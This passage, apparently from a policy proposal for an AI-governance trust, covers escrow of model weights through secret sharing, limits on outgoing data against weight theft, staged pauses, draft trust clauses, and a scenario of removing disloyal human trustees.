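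The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to share a key this way in 1979. Suppose the key is a number *s*. A computer picks a random curve of the form *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² and gives each custodian one point on it. Three points are enough to work out the whole curve, and so the value of *s*. With only two points, every value of *s* remains possible, so two dishonest custodians learn nothing. (The real method uses a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock.)

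Escrow gives successors a copy of the model but leaves the trustees with theirs. To make copying harder, data centres could permanently limit how much data leaves them each day. At 100 gigabytes a day, the two-terabyte model would take 20 days to copy out. But 100 gigabytes is only about 17 billion words of text, or 17 words a day for each of a billion users. The limit is therefore practical mainly for unreleased models that few people use, which are also the models a disloyal trustee would most want to take.

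A pause should come in stages. If the whole system stopped at once, users would suffer immediately, and the removal holder would come under pressure to let the trustees back in. The first stage would freeze training and new access while existing services continue. The second, if the danger grew, would stop everything except essential services, and the last would be a full shutdown. The terms below put these preparations into the draft trust.

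20. **Suppliers.** The trustees may run the system only where the data centre's operator has agreed to obey the Registrar's notices. Within an hour of a suspension or removal, the operator must cancel the trustee's access. An operator that obeys in good faith owes no damages.
21. **Copying.** For any unreleased model, operators must at all times limit outgoing data so that copying the weights would take at least 20 days.
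22. **Escrow.** Before using a new model, the trustees must deposit an encrypted copy with five custodians in different countries. Any three may unlock it, but only on the Tribunal's order and only for trustees in office. The Inspector must check that each copy works.
23. **Staff.** The trust must employ its staff directly, give them the reasons for a suspension or removal the same day, and guarantee their pay for six months. Nobody may punish them for refusing a removed trustee's orders.
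24. **Pause.** The Caretaker, or the trustees still able to act, must keep essential services running unless doing so is unsafe. Each essential user must have a tested alternative system.
25. **Rehearsals.** Once a year, the Registrar must rehearse a removal at one data centre, restore a model from escrow on separate machines, and publish how long each step took.

A rehearsal could reveal that an operator takes nine hours to cancel a password, or that nobody can start the escrowed model without an engineer who has since left. But someone could also use a supposed drill as cover for a real seizure. Limiting the rehearsal to one data centre reduces the damage, and at least two of the trust's other bodies should confirm the date privately.

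Suppose the Inspector suspends the five accused trustees at noon. If they are serving a foreign government and the computers are in a country that supports the trust, they should lose access by one o'clock, and police could secure the buildings that evening. If they are serving the government of the country where the computers are, the cloud provider would probably obey an order from that government rather than honour its agreement with the trust.

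The honest trustees could then ask the Tribunal to release the escrowed copy and restart the system in another country. They would need chips and a data centre that the favoured government could not shut down. A second working system would also give thieves another target. The five would still have their own system, but the government they served would no longer be the only one with access to the model.
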